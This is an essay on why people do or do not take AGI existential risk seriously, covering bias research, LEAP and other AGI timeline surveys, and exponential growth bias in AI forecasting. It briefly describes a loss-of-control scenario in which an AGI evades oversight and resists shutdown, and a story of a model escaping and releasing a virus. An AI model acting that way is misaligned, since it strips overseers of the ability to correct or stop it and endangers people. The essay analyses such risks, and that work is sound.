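# Public Awareness of AGI Feasibility and the Difficulty of Taking Very Large Risks Seriously

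## The judgments behind taking an AI catastrophe seriously

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, at least as well as skilled professionals. Some of the people who build and study AI think its arrival could end in catastrophe, or even human extinction. In 2023 a group of AI experts and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. Some people who hear such warnings treat them as a practical problem, much as they would a warning that a bridge was unsafe. Others shrug them off, or agree politely and change nothing. Psychologists have offered many explanations for this indifference, and some of them also help explain why other people are alarmed.

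### AGI and existential risk

No definition of AGI has won general agreement, and a person can consistently believe that AGI is close on one definition and far off on another. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, set the bar at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and measure it with tests that psychologists use on people. By that measure, they found that AI in October 2025 was narrower overall than an educated adult but far better at some specific tasks. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has asked for a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can. That is a much higher bar, since no single adult would meet it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) collects these definitions and rejects both, partly on the ground that human thinking is not general.

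The term "existential risk" is older and more settled. Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He contrasted it with "endurable" risks, such as a conventional world war or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, which would be horrible but from which humanity could recover. An AI that outlived its makers would arguably be Earth-originating intelligent life itself, so in discussions of AI it is clearer to define an existential risk as a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, adds that humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so the catastrophe is dying out early.

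AGI could cause a catastrophe if a system that could plan far ahead, evade oversight and resist shutdown slipped out of human control. If its goals were incompatible with human survival, there would be no chance to correct the mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes "loss of control" as AI operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". It concluded in February 2026 that existing systems lacked the abilities for this but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that experts' views on the likelihood vary widely. Some have since grown more alarmed. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported in September that Paul Christiano, who works on making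 AI systems pursue the goals people intend, now saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly "in the very near term". Brown (2026), in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, reported on American television the same month that people in the industry thought extinction was possible within the decade.

### Five judgments

Anyone who acts on a warning like that has accepted five judgments, knowingly or not. Suppose Elena, who runs a pharmacy, reads a news story like Brown's. If she rejects any one of the five, she can dismiss the warning.

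1. It can happen. Elena may think that a computer only rearranges other people's words and will never match a pharmacist's judgment. Then AGI holds no danger for her, whatever date the experts put on it.
2. It can happen soon. She may grant that such a machine is possible and place it in her great-grandchildren's lifetime, in which case it is their problem.
3. It is likely enough to matter. She may expect AGI within ten years and also expect engineers to keep it in hand, as they have done with aircraft.
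4. It would be bad beyond ordinary disasters. She may file it with recessions and floods, which people get through.
5. It calls for action now. She may accept everything so far and conclude that nothing anyone could do today would help, or that somebody better placed is already doing it.

None of these answers is foolish on its face, and some may be right, but they answer different questions. A graph of AI progress could change Elena's mind about the second judgment but not the fourth. If she and her neighbour both say they are not worried, their reasons may be entirely different.

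Someone can doubt the second judgment, that the danger will come soon, and still have reason to take it seriously. If making AGI safe takes thirty years of work, a danger forty years away already needs attention. Anyone who dismisses the danger because it is not coming soon must also assume that there will be enough time to deal with it later.

Most people, of course, hold these views by degrees. The first three then behave like probabilities in a chain:

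chance of catastrophe from AGI by some date = (chance that AGI is possible) × (chance that it arrives by then, if possible) × (chance that it ends in catastrophe, if it arrives)

Suppose Elena puts the first three judgments at 90%, 50% and 10%, which multiply to an overall figure of 4.5%. Her neighbour agrees about the first but puts the others at 10% and 1%, which gives 0.09%. Neither of them rejects any of the three outright, yet Elena's estimate of the danger is fifty times her neighbour's. The figures are invented, but they illustrate a general pattern in which moderate differences at each step multiply into a very large difference at the end. The fourth and fifth judgments concern how much a loss would matter and what anyone could usefully do, so a person can get the probability exactly right and still be wrong about both.

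### Heuristics, biases and a "different mode of thinking"

People seldom do this multiplication. They use heuristics, which are mental shortcuts that quickly give a good approximate answer in many cases. These shortcuts also produce biases, which are systematic errors, meaning that people repeatedly err in the same direction rather than at random. In a famous demonstration, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, a bright former philosophy student who had marched against nuclear power, and asked people to rank statements about her by probability. Of 88 undergraduates, 89% ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". The first statement can't be more probable than the second, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The students had judged probability by how closely each statement resembled Linda's description. Psychologists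 call this error the conjunction fallacy.

*Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) applied this research to human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky was then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an early organisation concerned with the dangers of AI. He drafted the paper in August 2006, and it was published as a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. It reports no experiments of his own. He went through the known biases one at a time and asked how each would affect a person thinking about extinction. These included the availability heuristic (judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind), scope insensitivity (placing much the same value on preventing a harm however many people it affects) and the tendency of bystanders in a group to ignore an emergency that each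 would report if alone.

He argues that people make all the same errors in thinking about existential risks as they do in thinking generally, and that higher stakes do not correct them. People in these experiments are not erring on purpose, he says, so telling them that the survival of humankind is at issue would not show them how to do better. He cites studies that paid for accuracy and still found the biases, including one that offered participants in China the equivalent of three months' salary. Later evidence weakens this argument a little. In a replication of the Linda experiment, 58% of participants made the error; modest payments reduced the rate to 33%, and letting people consult two others reduced it to about 17%. Incentives and consultation therefore do help, at least with a puzzle whose answer is plain once somebody points it out. It is much less clear whether they would help with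 a question like AGI, where nobody in the group knows the answer.

Near the end of the chapter, Yudkowsky makes the bolder claim that catastrophes larger than any in written history, especially extinction, seem to put people into a "different mode of thinking". People who would never hurt a child hear about an existential risk and say that perhaps the human species does not deserve to survive. People who would be horrified by a proposal to destroy Paris calmly discuss the death of everyone. He argues that this is because people react more to descriptions of events than to the events themselves, and they associate "the end of the world" with myths, novels and films, where a sad ending is a matter of taste.

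Many readers will recognise the behaviour, but it is thin evidence. Yudkowsky calls it "only an anecdotal observation" and says that no experimental literature on the psychology of existential risk yet existed. The calm also has more ordinary explanations. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely has answered "no" at the third judgment, and will talk about it calmly without any special mode of thought at the fourth. People can also take a risk seriously and still discuss it calmly, as an oncologist can with cancer.

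Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, extended Yudkowsky's list to AI in particular. Under twenty headings, they describe how each bias might distort the views of the public, AI developers and policymakers, and what might correct it. They chose biases that seemed relevant to AI and dropped those for which they could find no meaningful example. This is a reasonable way to generate hypotheses about how biases could shape people's views of AI. They proposed experiments to test many of these hypotheses but ran none, so the paper doesn't establish how often the biases have these effects.

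### When a bias explains a disagreement

A bias can explain an error only if someone has shown that there is an error. This is easy in the laboratory, because the experimenter knows the right answer. Experimenters can also see that people err in both directions.

Inflation first. MBA students who were about to travel to Bangkok said how much they would pay for insurance against terrorism. Those who considered cover for the flight home alone offered $17.19 on average, and those who considered cover for the entire trip, flight home included, offered $7.44. The narrower policy called up a definite picture, and the picture was worth more than twice as much as the protection. A detailed story about AI, in which a named company's model escapes, hires a laboratory and releases a virus, can gain plausibility in the same way, although every added detail makes the story less probable. (So can a detailed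 reassurance, as Yudkowsky notes, if it rests on five separate safeguards all holding.)

People make the opposite error when something can happen in many ways, underestimating the chance that it will. Participants in another experiment could bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red. They consistently preferred the second bet, though it wins 48% of the time (0.9⁷) and the first wins 52% (1 − 0.9⁷). Roy-Stang and Davies apply this to AI, arguing that if many developers each have a small chance of reaching AGI, people will tend to underestimate the chance that at least one does. They make the same argument about the many ways of losing control. The arithmetic assumes that the tries are independent. If all the developers would fail for the same reason, adding more of them does little to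 raise the chance that one succeeds.

In both experiments, a calculation or a simple point of logic shows who is wrong, but there is no such check for AGI. Doubters can say that believers have watched too many films, believers can say that doubters cannot imagine what has never happened, and both can cite real research. Yudkowsky closed his review by warning against arguing this way. He wrote that anyone who suspects an opponent of a psychological error should first demolish the factual errors that follow from it, and asked, "if there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?" His example is a dispute over whether machine intelligence would grow slowly or very fast. One writer had treated slow growth as the more mature and sophisticated idea, but the speed is a technical question that psychology cannot answer.

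Knowing about biases can even make matters worse. Yudkowsky cites experiments by the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, in which politically knowledgeable students were more prone to biased reasoning about gun control and affirmative action because they knew more that they could use against arguments they disliked. A list of biases can be used the same way. Believers can be overconfident too, and Yudkowsky gives himself as an example. He had once put a 90% chance on AI being developed between 2005 and 2025, with the probability peaking in 2018, but by the time he wrote the chapter he thought that statement was "complete gibberish".

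There is some evidence that informed people's disagreements about existential risk from AI come more from causal claims and forecasts than from values. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to analyze arguments about AI made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. It paired 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones and, wherever two contradicted each other, looked for the premises behind the disagreement. Of these underlying disagreements, 40% concerned cause and effect, 26% forecasts, 19% present facts and 11% values. For example, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who thinks the dangers are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of AGI is impossible, both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety work to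 keep up and whether the world could recover from a failure.

In Elena's terms, these two agree about the fourth judgment and disagree about the second and third, so we shouldn't assume that doubters are unable to grasp how bad extinction would be. Either side could still be biased. Koçak and colleagues studied the arguments people gave, not why they gave them, and someone whose forecast comes from wishful thinking or dread will still present it as a forecast. Podcast guests are also a small and unusually articulate group.

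## When the public and experts expect human-level AI

Survey estimates of when human-level AI will arrive range from two years away to never. Staff of AI companies tend to give early dates. Larger and more mixed panels of experts settle around the middle of the century, as do superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. The public's answers depend so much on the wording of the question that it is hard to tell whether the public expects AGI sooner or later than experts do.

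### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to collect forecasts about AI. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that public debate about AI seldom produces forecasts precise enough to be proven wrong. To get more precise forecasts, they questioned the same 339 experts every month: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The institute also questions 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

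Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the institute asked the panel about AGI, which it defined as an AI system on the open market that meets two conditions. The system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of that job's economically useful non-physical tasks, with human performance fixed at its 2025 level. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

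A system that outperformed nine in ten lawyers, programmers and accountants but did worse than good psychotherapists would not meet this high bar, and neither would a more capable system that its developer kept for internal use. Either system could still do great harm before the panel's date for AGI.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%. Assuming it comes this century, the median expert's central date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a slightly earlier central date, 2047.

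It is easy to read this as "experts expect AGI by 2050", but 2050 is the halfway point only for those futures in which AGI arrives before 2100. To get the overall chance, multiply the two figures:

chance of AGI by 2050 = 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%

The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. For planning, the 20% chance by 2039 may matter more than the date when the chance reaches 50%. A one-in-five chance within thirteen years is high for something many people regard as science fiction, and some advances have already come sooner than the panel's shorter-range forecasts predicted.

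The panelists forecast when more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists, which may not be when it first exists. No official body will certify AGI, so the institute had to settle the question some other way, and a vote of informed people is reasonable. Agreement may lag behind the technology. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040, followed by ten years of argument over whether it deserves the name, should answer 2050. Agreement could also come too early, if a system impressed the panel and then turned out to fail in some occupations. The vote is also hypothetical, because LEAP is due to run for only three years.

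The Forecasting Research Institute has itself mistaken a forecast about a vote for a forecast about AI. In LEAP's first survey, it described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked what share of panelists would eventually pick each description as the best match. The average expert expected 23% to pick the rapid one, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The institute first announced this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that she will win the election, so an expected share of the vote does not show how likely the outcome is. The institute corrected the wording in late 2025 after readers objected. For the AGI question, it did ask for a probability, so the 80% does not have this problem.

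LEAP panelists also rated how much they expected AI to matter by 2040, whatever it is called. They used the Technological Richter Scale, forecaster Nate Silver's ten-level ranking of technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("of the century"), agriculture at level 9 ("of the millennium") and the rise of humans at level 10. The panel answered in the summer of 2025 and again nine months later.

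| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters started out more sceptical than the experts and closed about half the gap, while the public barely moved. The gap between the public and the superforecasters therefore doubled, from 0.32 of a level to 0.64. Over the nine months, 74% of individuals stayed within one level of their earlier forecast and 15% rose by more than one level. The averages hide the other 11%, whose forecasts fell by more than one level.

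These answers also suggest that the date of AGI is a poor guide to when AI will change the world. The average expert gave a 35% chance that AI will reach level 9 or 10, comparable to agriculture or the rise of humans, by 2040, well above the roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039 implied by the median expert's dates. Many panelists apparently think AI could transform society while still failing the institute's test in some occupations.

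### AI researchers, 2022 and 2023

Before LEAP, the best-known expert timelines came from Katja Grace and colleagues' surveys of published AI researchers. The surveys asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform humans at every task. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), reports that the median date for an even chance of reaching this milestone moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The 2,778 researchers surveyed in 2023 also gave a 10% chance of reaching it by 2027, provided that nothing disrupted scientific work.

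The 2023 survey appeared in a journal only in October 2025, so it can look more recent than it is. Its respondents had seen GPT-4 but none of the systems in use today. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still called it the most recent large survey of experts. LEAP has since collected newer forecasts from a smaller but broader group.

The estimates of 2060, 2047 and LEAP's 2050 do not show that experts stopped revising their views after 2023, because LEAP asked different people a different question. Where the method stayed the same, Sarma and colleagues found that dates generally moved earlier. The central estimates from prediction markets and from models based on the growth of computing power now fall in the 2030s. Sarma and colleagues regard the agreement between independent methods as a stronger signal than any one of them, though all have serious faults. That signal is probably somewhat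 weaker than it looks, since the people who answer surveys, trade in prediction markets and build the models all read much the same news and often one another's work.

Wording had a large effect even on these specialists' forecasts. Grace and colleagues also asked when labour would be fully automated, and the median date was 2164 in the 2022 survey and 2116 in the 2023 survey. Jobs are made up of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do every job. Yet the median date for full automation of labour in the 2023 survey was 69 years later than the one for every task. The two dates can't both reflect a considered view of the same future. Perhaps respondents thought of things computers might do when asked about tasks, but of nurses, priests and judges when asked about jobs.

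Sarma and colleagues report that asking the question differently can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. That is about as large as the shift between 2022 and 2023. The direction of that shift is more trustworthy than either year's estimate.

Better definitions would not remove all the disagreement. According to Sarma and colleagues, people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data reach very different conclusions. In LEAP, too, the differences between individual experts are far larger than the differences between professions.

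### Staff of AI companies

The heads of AI companies have given much earlier dates than the experts' medians. The Forecasting Research Institute collected several of their predictions from 2025. In January, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI would probably come during President Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Demis Hassabis said in August that AGI might take five to ten years, possibly towards the lower end.

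Chief executives have products to sell and investors to persuade, so their employees' views are of more interest. In August 2026 Anthropic put mostly the same questions to its staff and to a large sample of American adults. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that 91% of responding staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of US adults. The two groups disagreed about how AI would progress, though they largely agreed about what it could already do.

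The 91% doesn't measure the share of staff who expect AGI by 2030, because a system might make a Nobel-level discovery in chemistry and still be unable to run a school. But like a question about AGI, this one concerns how fast the technology will improve, and Anthropic told respondents to consider only what would be technically possible, whether or not anyone used it.

The two samples differ in ways that affect the comparison. According to a detailed summary on a Korean developers' forum, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the 10,980 American adults had volunteered for an online panel run by the polling company Morning Consult, which weighted their answers to match the population. The 1,334 staff came from all departments and answered an internal poll, which was not weighted. The public could answer "don't know", whereas staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option. Between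 12% and 21% of the public chose "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers left them out of the percentages. If the Nobel question was typical, only about 31% to 34% of all the adults asked said yes.

When Morning Consult repeated the survey in September with 7,613 adults, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%, the largest change on any question. The rise may reflect AI news in the intervening weeks, or partly chance, but either way a single figure makes the public's view look more settled than it was.

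Self-selection must partly explain why the staff are so much more confident. Anyone who thinks that AI is about to stall has little reason to join Anthropic, a company that "built itself around the fear that AI could end humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*), so the staff were likely to expect powerful AI before they worked in an AI laboratory. Those who answered an internal poll about the future of AI may also have been keener than those who didn't.

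Financial interest could also bias the staff's answers. Nolan describes Anthropic as a public company worth $1 trillion, and a valuation like that depends on people believing that AI will soon do extraordinary things. Even sincere answers could be affected, because people find it easier to believe what their employer's success requires. However, more than half the staff thought that by 2030 AI could do 80% or more of what their jobs now involve. Most people would find that uncomfortable to believe about themselves, so this finding does not look much like wishful thinking.

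Sacher and colleagues instead favour the explanation that the staff have had more experience of what AI can do. Among Anthropic's staff, 59% said that AI cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, calculated that by August the company's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. An employee who supervises such agents all day has seen evidence of AI's abilities that Elena has not seen at her pharmacy.

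The agreement about present abilities fits this account less well. If the staff knew much more about AI, they might also rate today's systems higher. The agreement also counts against the idea that they simply exaggerate, since they would presumably exaggerate present abilities too. The staff may have seen more of how quickly AI is improving. To separate experience from self-selection, researchers would need to question people before and after they join an AI company, or find equally heavy users who work elsewhere.

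Part of the gap may reflect differences in people's jobs rather than in their views about the future of AI. Only 5% of US workers expected AI to be able to do 80% of their job by 2030, but US workers include roofers and nurses, while a software company's employees work mostly at a screen.

LEAP's panel includes industry experts, economists and others, so it offers a rough check on whether working in the AI industry makes people more optimistic about AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute made 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups in the first three surveys. Only 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. So industry experts as a group did not forecast noticeably faster progress than economists did. But only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, too few to reveal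 much about the staff of leading laboratories.

### The public

Anthropic's survey makes the American public look cautious, and so does LEAP. In LEAP's first three surveys, the public's median forecast was for less progress than the experts' in 71% of cases and for more in 21%. For example, the public expected self-driving cars to provide 12% of US rideshare trips by the end of 2030, and the experts expected 20%. (The superforecasters, at 8%, were more cautious than either.)

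Americans surveyed in 2023 expected advanced AI sooner than forecasters and AI researchers did. The Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to the moral standing of AI, asked a nationally representative sample when various kinds of AI would arrive, as part of its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The median answers were two years for AGI and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence. At about the same time, users of the forecasting website Metaculus put AGI in August 2032, nine years away, and AI researchers gave 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task.

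The Sentience Institute had left all three terms undefined to record what people understood by them. The order of the answers suggests that many respondents took "artificial general intelligence" to mean something less than human-level AI. That was understandable in 2023, when millions of people had just encountered a chatbot that could fairly be called "general" because it would talk about anything. The two-year figure therefore doesn't measure when Americans expected machines to do nearly all intellectual work. The five-year figure for human-level AI is perhaps a better guide, though respondents could still have taken "human-level" to mean anything from holding a conversation to running a hospital.

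Definitions can change a forecast even among enthusiasts. Metaculus also had a question on "weak" AGI, with easier criteria, and its users expected weak AGI to arrive in 2026, about six years before the full version. The Forecasting Research Institute's definitions of AGI are not entirely consistent either. A footnote to its 2026 results describes AGI as AI that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which differs from the main definition in both the standard of comparison and the range of work covered.

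The public can look far more doubtful when researchers spell out a demanding definition. For *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) surveyed a random sample of adults in Sweden between June and October 2024, inviting 4,046 people and receiving 1,026 replies. They asked whether AI would lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans, without using the term AGI. Only 28.4% thought it would. Those who said yes then chose a date on a scale from less than one year to more than twenty, and Connolly and colleagues report that AGI was expected to be more than twenty years away.

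The median American in one survey expected AGI within two years, while most Swedes in the other did not expect it at all. The difference can't all be attributed to the definition, because the surveys took place in different countries a year apart, and Connolly and colleagues first asked whether it would happen and then when, which makes "never" an easy answer to give. Still, "all types of jobs" includes plumbing and childcare, so a person could reasonably expect AI to match every lawyer and programmer by 2030 and answer no.

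The results also depend on who agrees to take part. LEAP's public sample consists largely of people who had been "especially engaged" in earlier research. The institute weights them to match the US population, but weighting by characteristics such as age and education cannot make engaged people typical. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, which used a panel recruited through random sampling of home addresses, found that in August 2024, 17% of US adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years. In LEAP's survey of spring 2026, the figure for the public was 42%. Public opinion may have changed between the surveys, but the experts in the two studies were almost equally positive (56% and 57.5%), so it is more likely that LEAP's public sample is friendlier to AI than the public at large. Its members may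 well also be unusual in how soon they expect human-level AI, although that is a separate question.

### Hearing of AGI, thinking it possible and expecting it soon

Commentators often explain public calm by saying that people "don't know about AGI". That could mean that people have never heard of it, that they have heard of it and think it impossible, or that they think it possible but far off. Pollsters can easily mistake one of these for another.

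Elena may never have heard the term AGI but be sure that a machine will replace her within ten years, while her neighbour may have read three books on AGI and concluded that it is nonsense. If a pollster asks only who has heard of AGI, the neighbour will seem aware and Elena ignorant, although she is the one who expects it. Asking only for a date creates the opposite problem, because people who have never heard the term can still enter a number, and their guesses count toward the median like everyone else's. Offering a "don't know" option helps a little, judging by Anthropic's survey, but only if people admit that they have no opinion.

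The median forecast for AGI depends on whether a survey counts the people who think it will never come. Suppose that 30 people in a hundred think AGI will come, typically in about ten years, and the other 70 think it never will. The median answer is "ten years" among the believers and "never" among the whole group, and both figures are correct. Connolly and colleagues included "never" among the possible dates, so the doubters stayed in the total. LEAP's 80% similarly reflects its expert panelists' doubts about whether AGI will come this century, which any headline that quotes 2050 without it leaves out.

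In the Swedish survey, 33.9% thought that AI would lead to superintelligent machines beyond human control, while 28.4% thought it would match people at every type of job. Some respondents had apparently rejected AGI, as the survey described it, while accepting the outcome that makes other people afraid of it. These views are compatible, because a machine could escape human control without being able to do manual jobs such as fitting kitchens.

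## Why rapid progress is underestimated

People tend to greatly underestimate quantities that keep doubling, a tendency psychologists call exponential growth bias. Some measures of AI's abilities have doubled every few months, so the bias offers a simple explanation of why people might place AGI too far in the future. Experiments leave little doubt that the bias exists, but it can't be the whole explanation, because forecasters who do the arithmetic correctly have also underestimated AI progress.

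### Exponential growth bias

Steady doubling looks slow for a long time. *Unaware or Unaccepting* (Meikle, 2018), a dissertation on how people judge AI, gives the example of a disease that starts with one person and doubles every day. After 27 days it has reached less than 1% of the world's population, but seven days later everyone has it.

*Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Wagenaar and Sagaria, 1975) tested how well people could extend a growing series by intuition when they saw it as numbers or as a graph. In the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, for example, each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so five steps later the series reaches about 22,000. The paper reported that it was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value, which here would be less than 2,200. Errors were larger when growth was faster. Neither an explanation of exponential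 growth nor everyday experience with things that grow improved participants' answers.

Economists Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff turned the bias into a single number in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (2016). If a quantity grows at rate r for n periods, a person expects it to multiply by

(1 + αr)ⁿ + (1 − α)rn

where α (alpha) measures how fully the person takes compounding into account. When α is 1, the formula reduces to (1 + r)ⁿ, which is correct compounding. When α is 0, it reduces to 1 + rn, a straight line, as if a savings account paid interest only on the original deposit. For a quantity that doubles every period, r is 1, and the formula gives these results:

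| Number of doublings | Correct compounding (α = 1) | Halfway (α = 0.5) | Straight line (α = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 4.9 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 63 | 11 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 3,335 | 21 |

After ten doublings, a person halfway between the two extremes expects only about 6% of the correct value. The bias matters much less over short spans. After three doublings, even someone who assumes straight-line growth is off by only a factor of two. Levy and Tasoff tested a sample representative of the US population, paying for accurate answers, and estimated that about a third of people had an α of 0.

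*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth*, by Lammers, Crusius and Gast, reports three studies from the United States in late March 2020 that suggest people can correct the error. In the first, Americans perceived the virus's growth as roughly linear, conservatives more so than liberals. In the other two, participants who were instructed to avoid the bias gave higher estimates of the virus's growth, which in turn raised their support for social distancing.

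Instruction worked here, though it had failed in 1975, and Levy and Tasoff had no success with a simple graph. Perhaps instruction works better when people care about the quantity and have watched it grow on the news. But such a warning corrects only the arithmetic. It can change people's minds about AI only if they agree that some ability of AI is doubling and will keep doubling.

### Experiments on AI progress

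Meikle argued that people underestimate how quickly AI has advanced and how quickly it is likely to advance, and compared its progress to the transcription of the human genome. In 1990, biochemists set out to transcribe the genome in 15 years, having transcribed one ten-thousandth of it in the previous year. At that pace they would have needed about 10,000 years, but they correctly predicted that computers would speed up the work. If their output had doubled every year, they would have finished during the thirteenth year, and the project did take 13 years.

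In *Unaware and Unaccepting* (2024), Meikle and Bonner concluded from two experiments with several hundred Americans that exponential growth bias leads people to underestimate what AI can do. They also found that people reject the unpleasant implications of rapid progress, even when they predicted the rate of progress themselves.

Meikle and Bonner attribute this resistance to motivated reasoning, the tendency to reach the conclusion one would prefer. In the University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*, Meikle compares it to a man with a 40% lifetime risk of cancer who, having always been healthy, puts his own risk at 20%. People do not want AI to be smarter than they are, Meikle says, and so they think it won't happen. (The same press release offers an accidental demonstration of how hard exponential growth is to picture. It values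 a penny doubled 64 times at more than 184 billion dollars, when the right figure is about 184 quadrillion, a million times as much.)

Unlike most claims of bias about AI, the finding about unpleasant implications does not depend on the true rate of future progress, which nobody knows. Participants seem to contradict themselves when they supply their own growth rate and then reject its consequences. But they may have had a reason other than a wish to avoid bad news. Someone can believe that computers will double in speed every two years and still deny that faster computers will ever be wiser than people, because they have a different view of what intelligence requires. A better test would compare how people react to welcome and unwelcome outcomes that follow equally well from the same growth rate.

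### Forecasting when AI will do a day's work

A real forecast can show how much of the underestimation is exponential growth bias. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models' abilities, tracks their "time horizon", the length of software task that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this length is the time a skilled person needs for the task. The AI usually finishes several times faster.

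METR pays professionals to do the tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI, and fits a curve to the AI's successes and failures. The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon at 50% success, and β (beta) is how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. An 80% chance of success then corresponds to tasks of length h × 0.25^(1/β). As long as β stays about the same from model to model, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so the two double together. METR has in fact found very similar trends for both.

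In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel when an AI would first reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours, roughly a working day. The best model at the start of the survey had reached 1.5 hours, so the horizon had to double about 2.4 times (log₂(8 / 1.5)). Dividing the time each group allowed by 2.4 gives the doubling time its forecast implies. The table assumes that each group meant the middle of the year it named.

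| Group | Median year for 8 hours | Implied doubling time | Median forecast for end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 11 months | 3.5 hours |
| Experts | 2030 | 21 months | 3.4 hours |
| Public | 2037 | 56 months | 3 hours |

All three groups expected much slower growth than METR had measured. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time of the 50% horizon at 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. At those rates, the 80% horizon would reach eight hours in August 2027, March 2027 or November 2026. Even the latest of these dates is about a year before the superforecasters' median and ten years before the public's.

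METR added its next measurement on May 8, while the survey was still open. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, more than double the starting figure and already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year. METR's November 20 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

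Exponential growth bias can't explain why the public's date is as late as 2037. In Levy and Tasoff's model, the most biased person possible assumes that growth is linear. The public expected the horizon to rise by 1.5 hours by the end of 2026. If it then kept rising by the same number of hours each month, it would reach eight hours in 2029. A straight line through the experts' own forecast for 2026 reaches eight hours in 2028, two years before their median date. Only the superforecasters' two answers fall on a straight line, which allows for no acceleration.

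Most forecasters therefore seem to have expected progress to slow. They may have had good reasons, or they may have answered the two questions separately without noticing that their answers were hard to reconcile. The line also depends on its starting point. If it started in 2019, when the horizon was close to zero, it would reach eight hours only in the 2050s.

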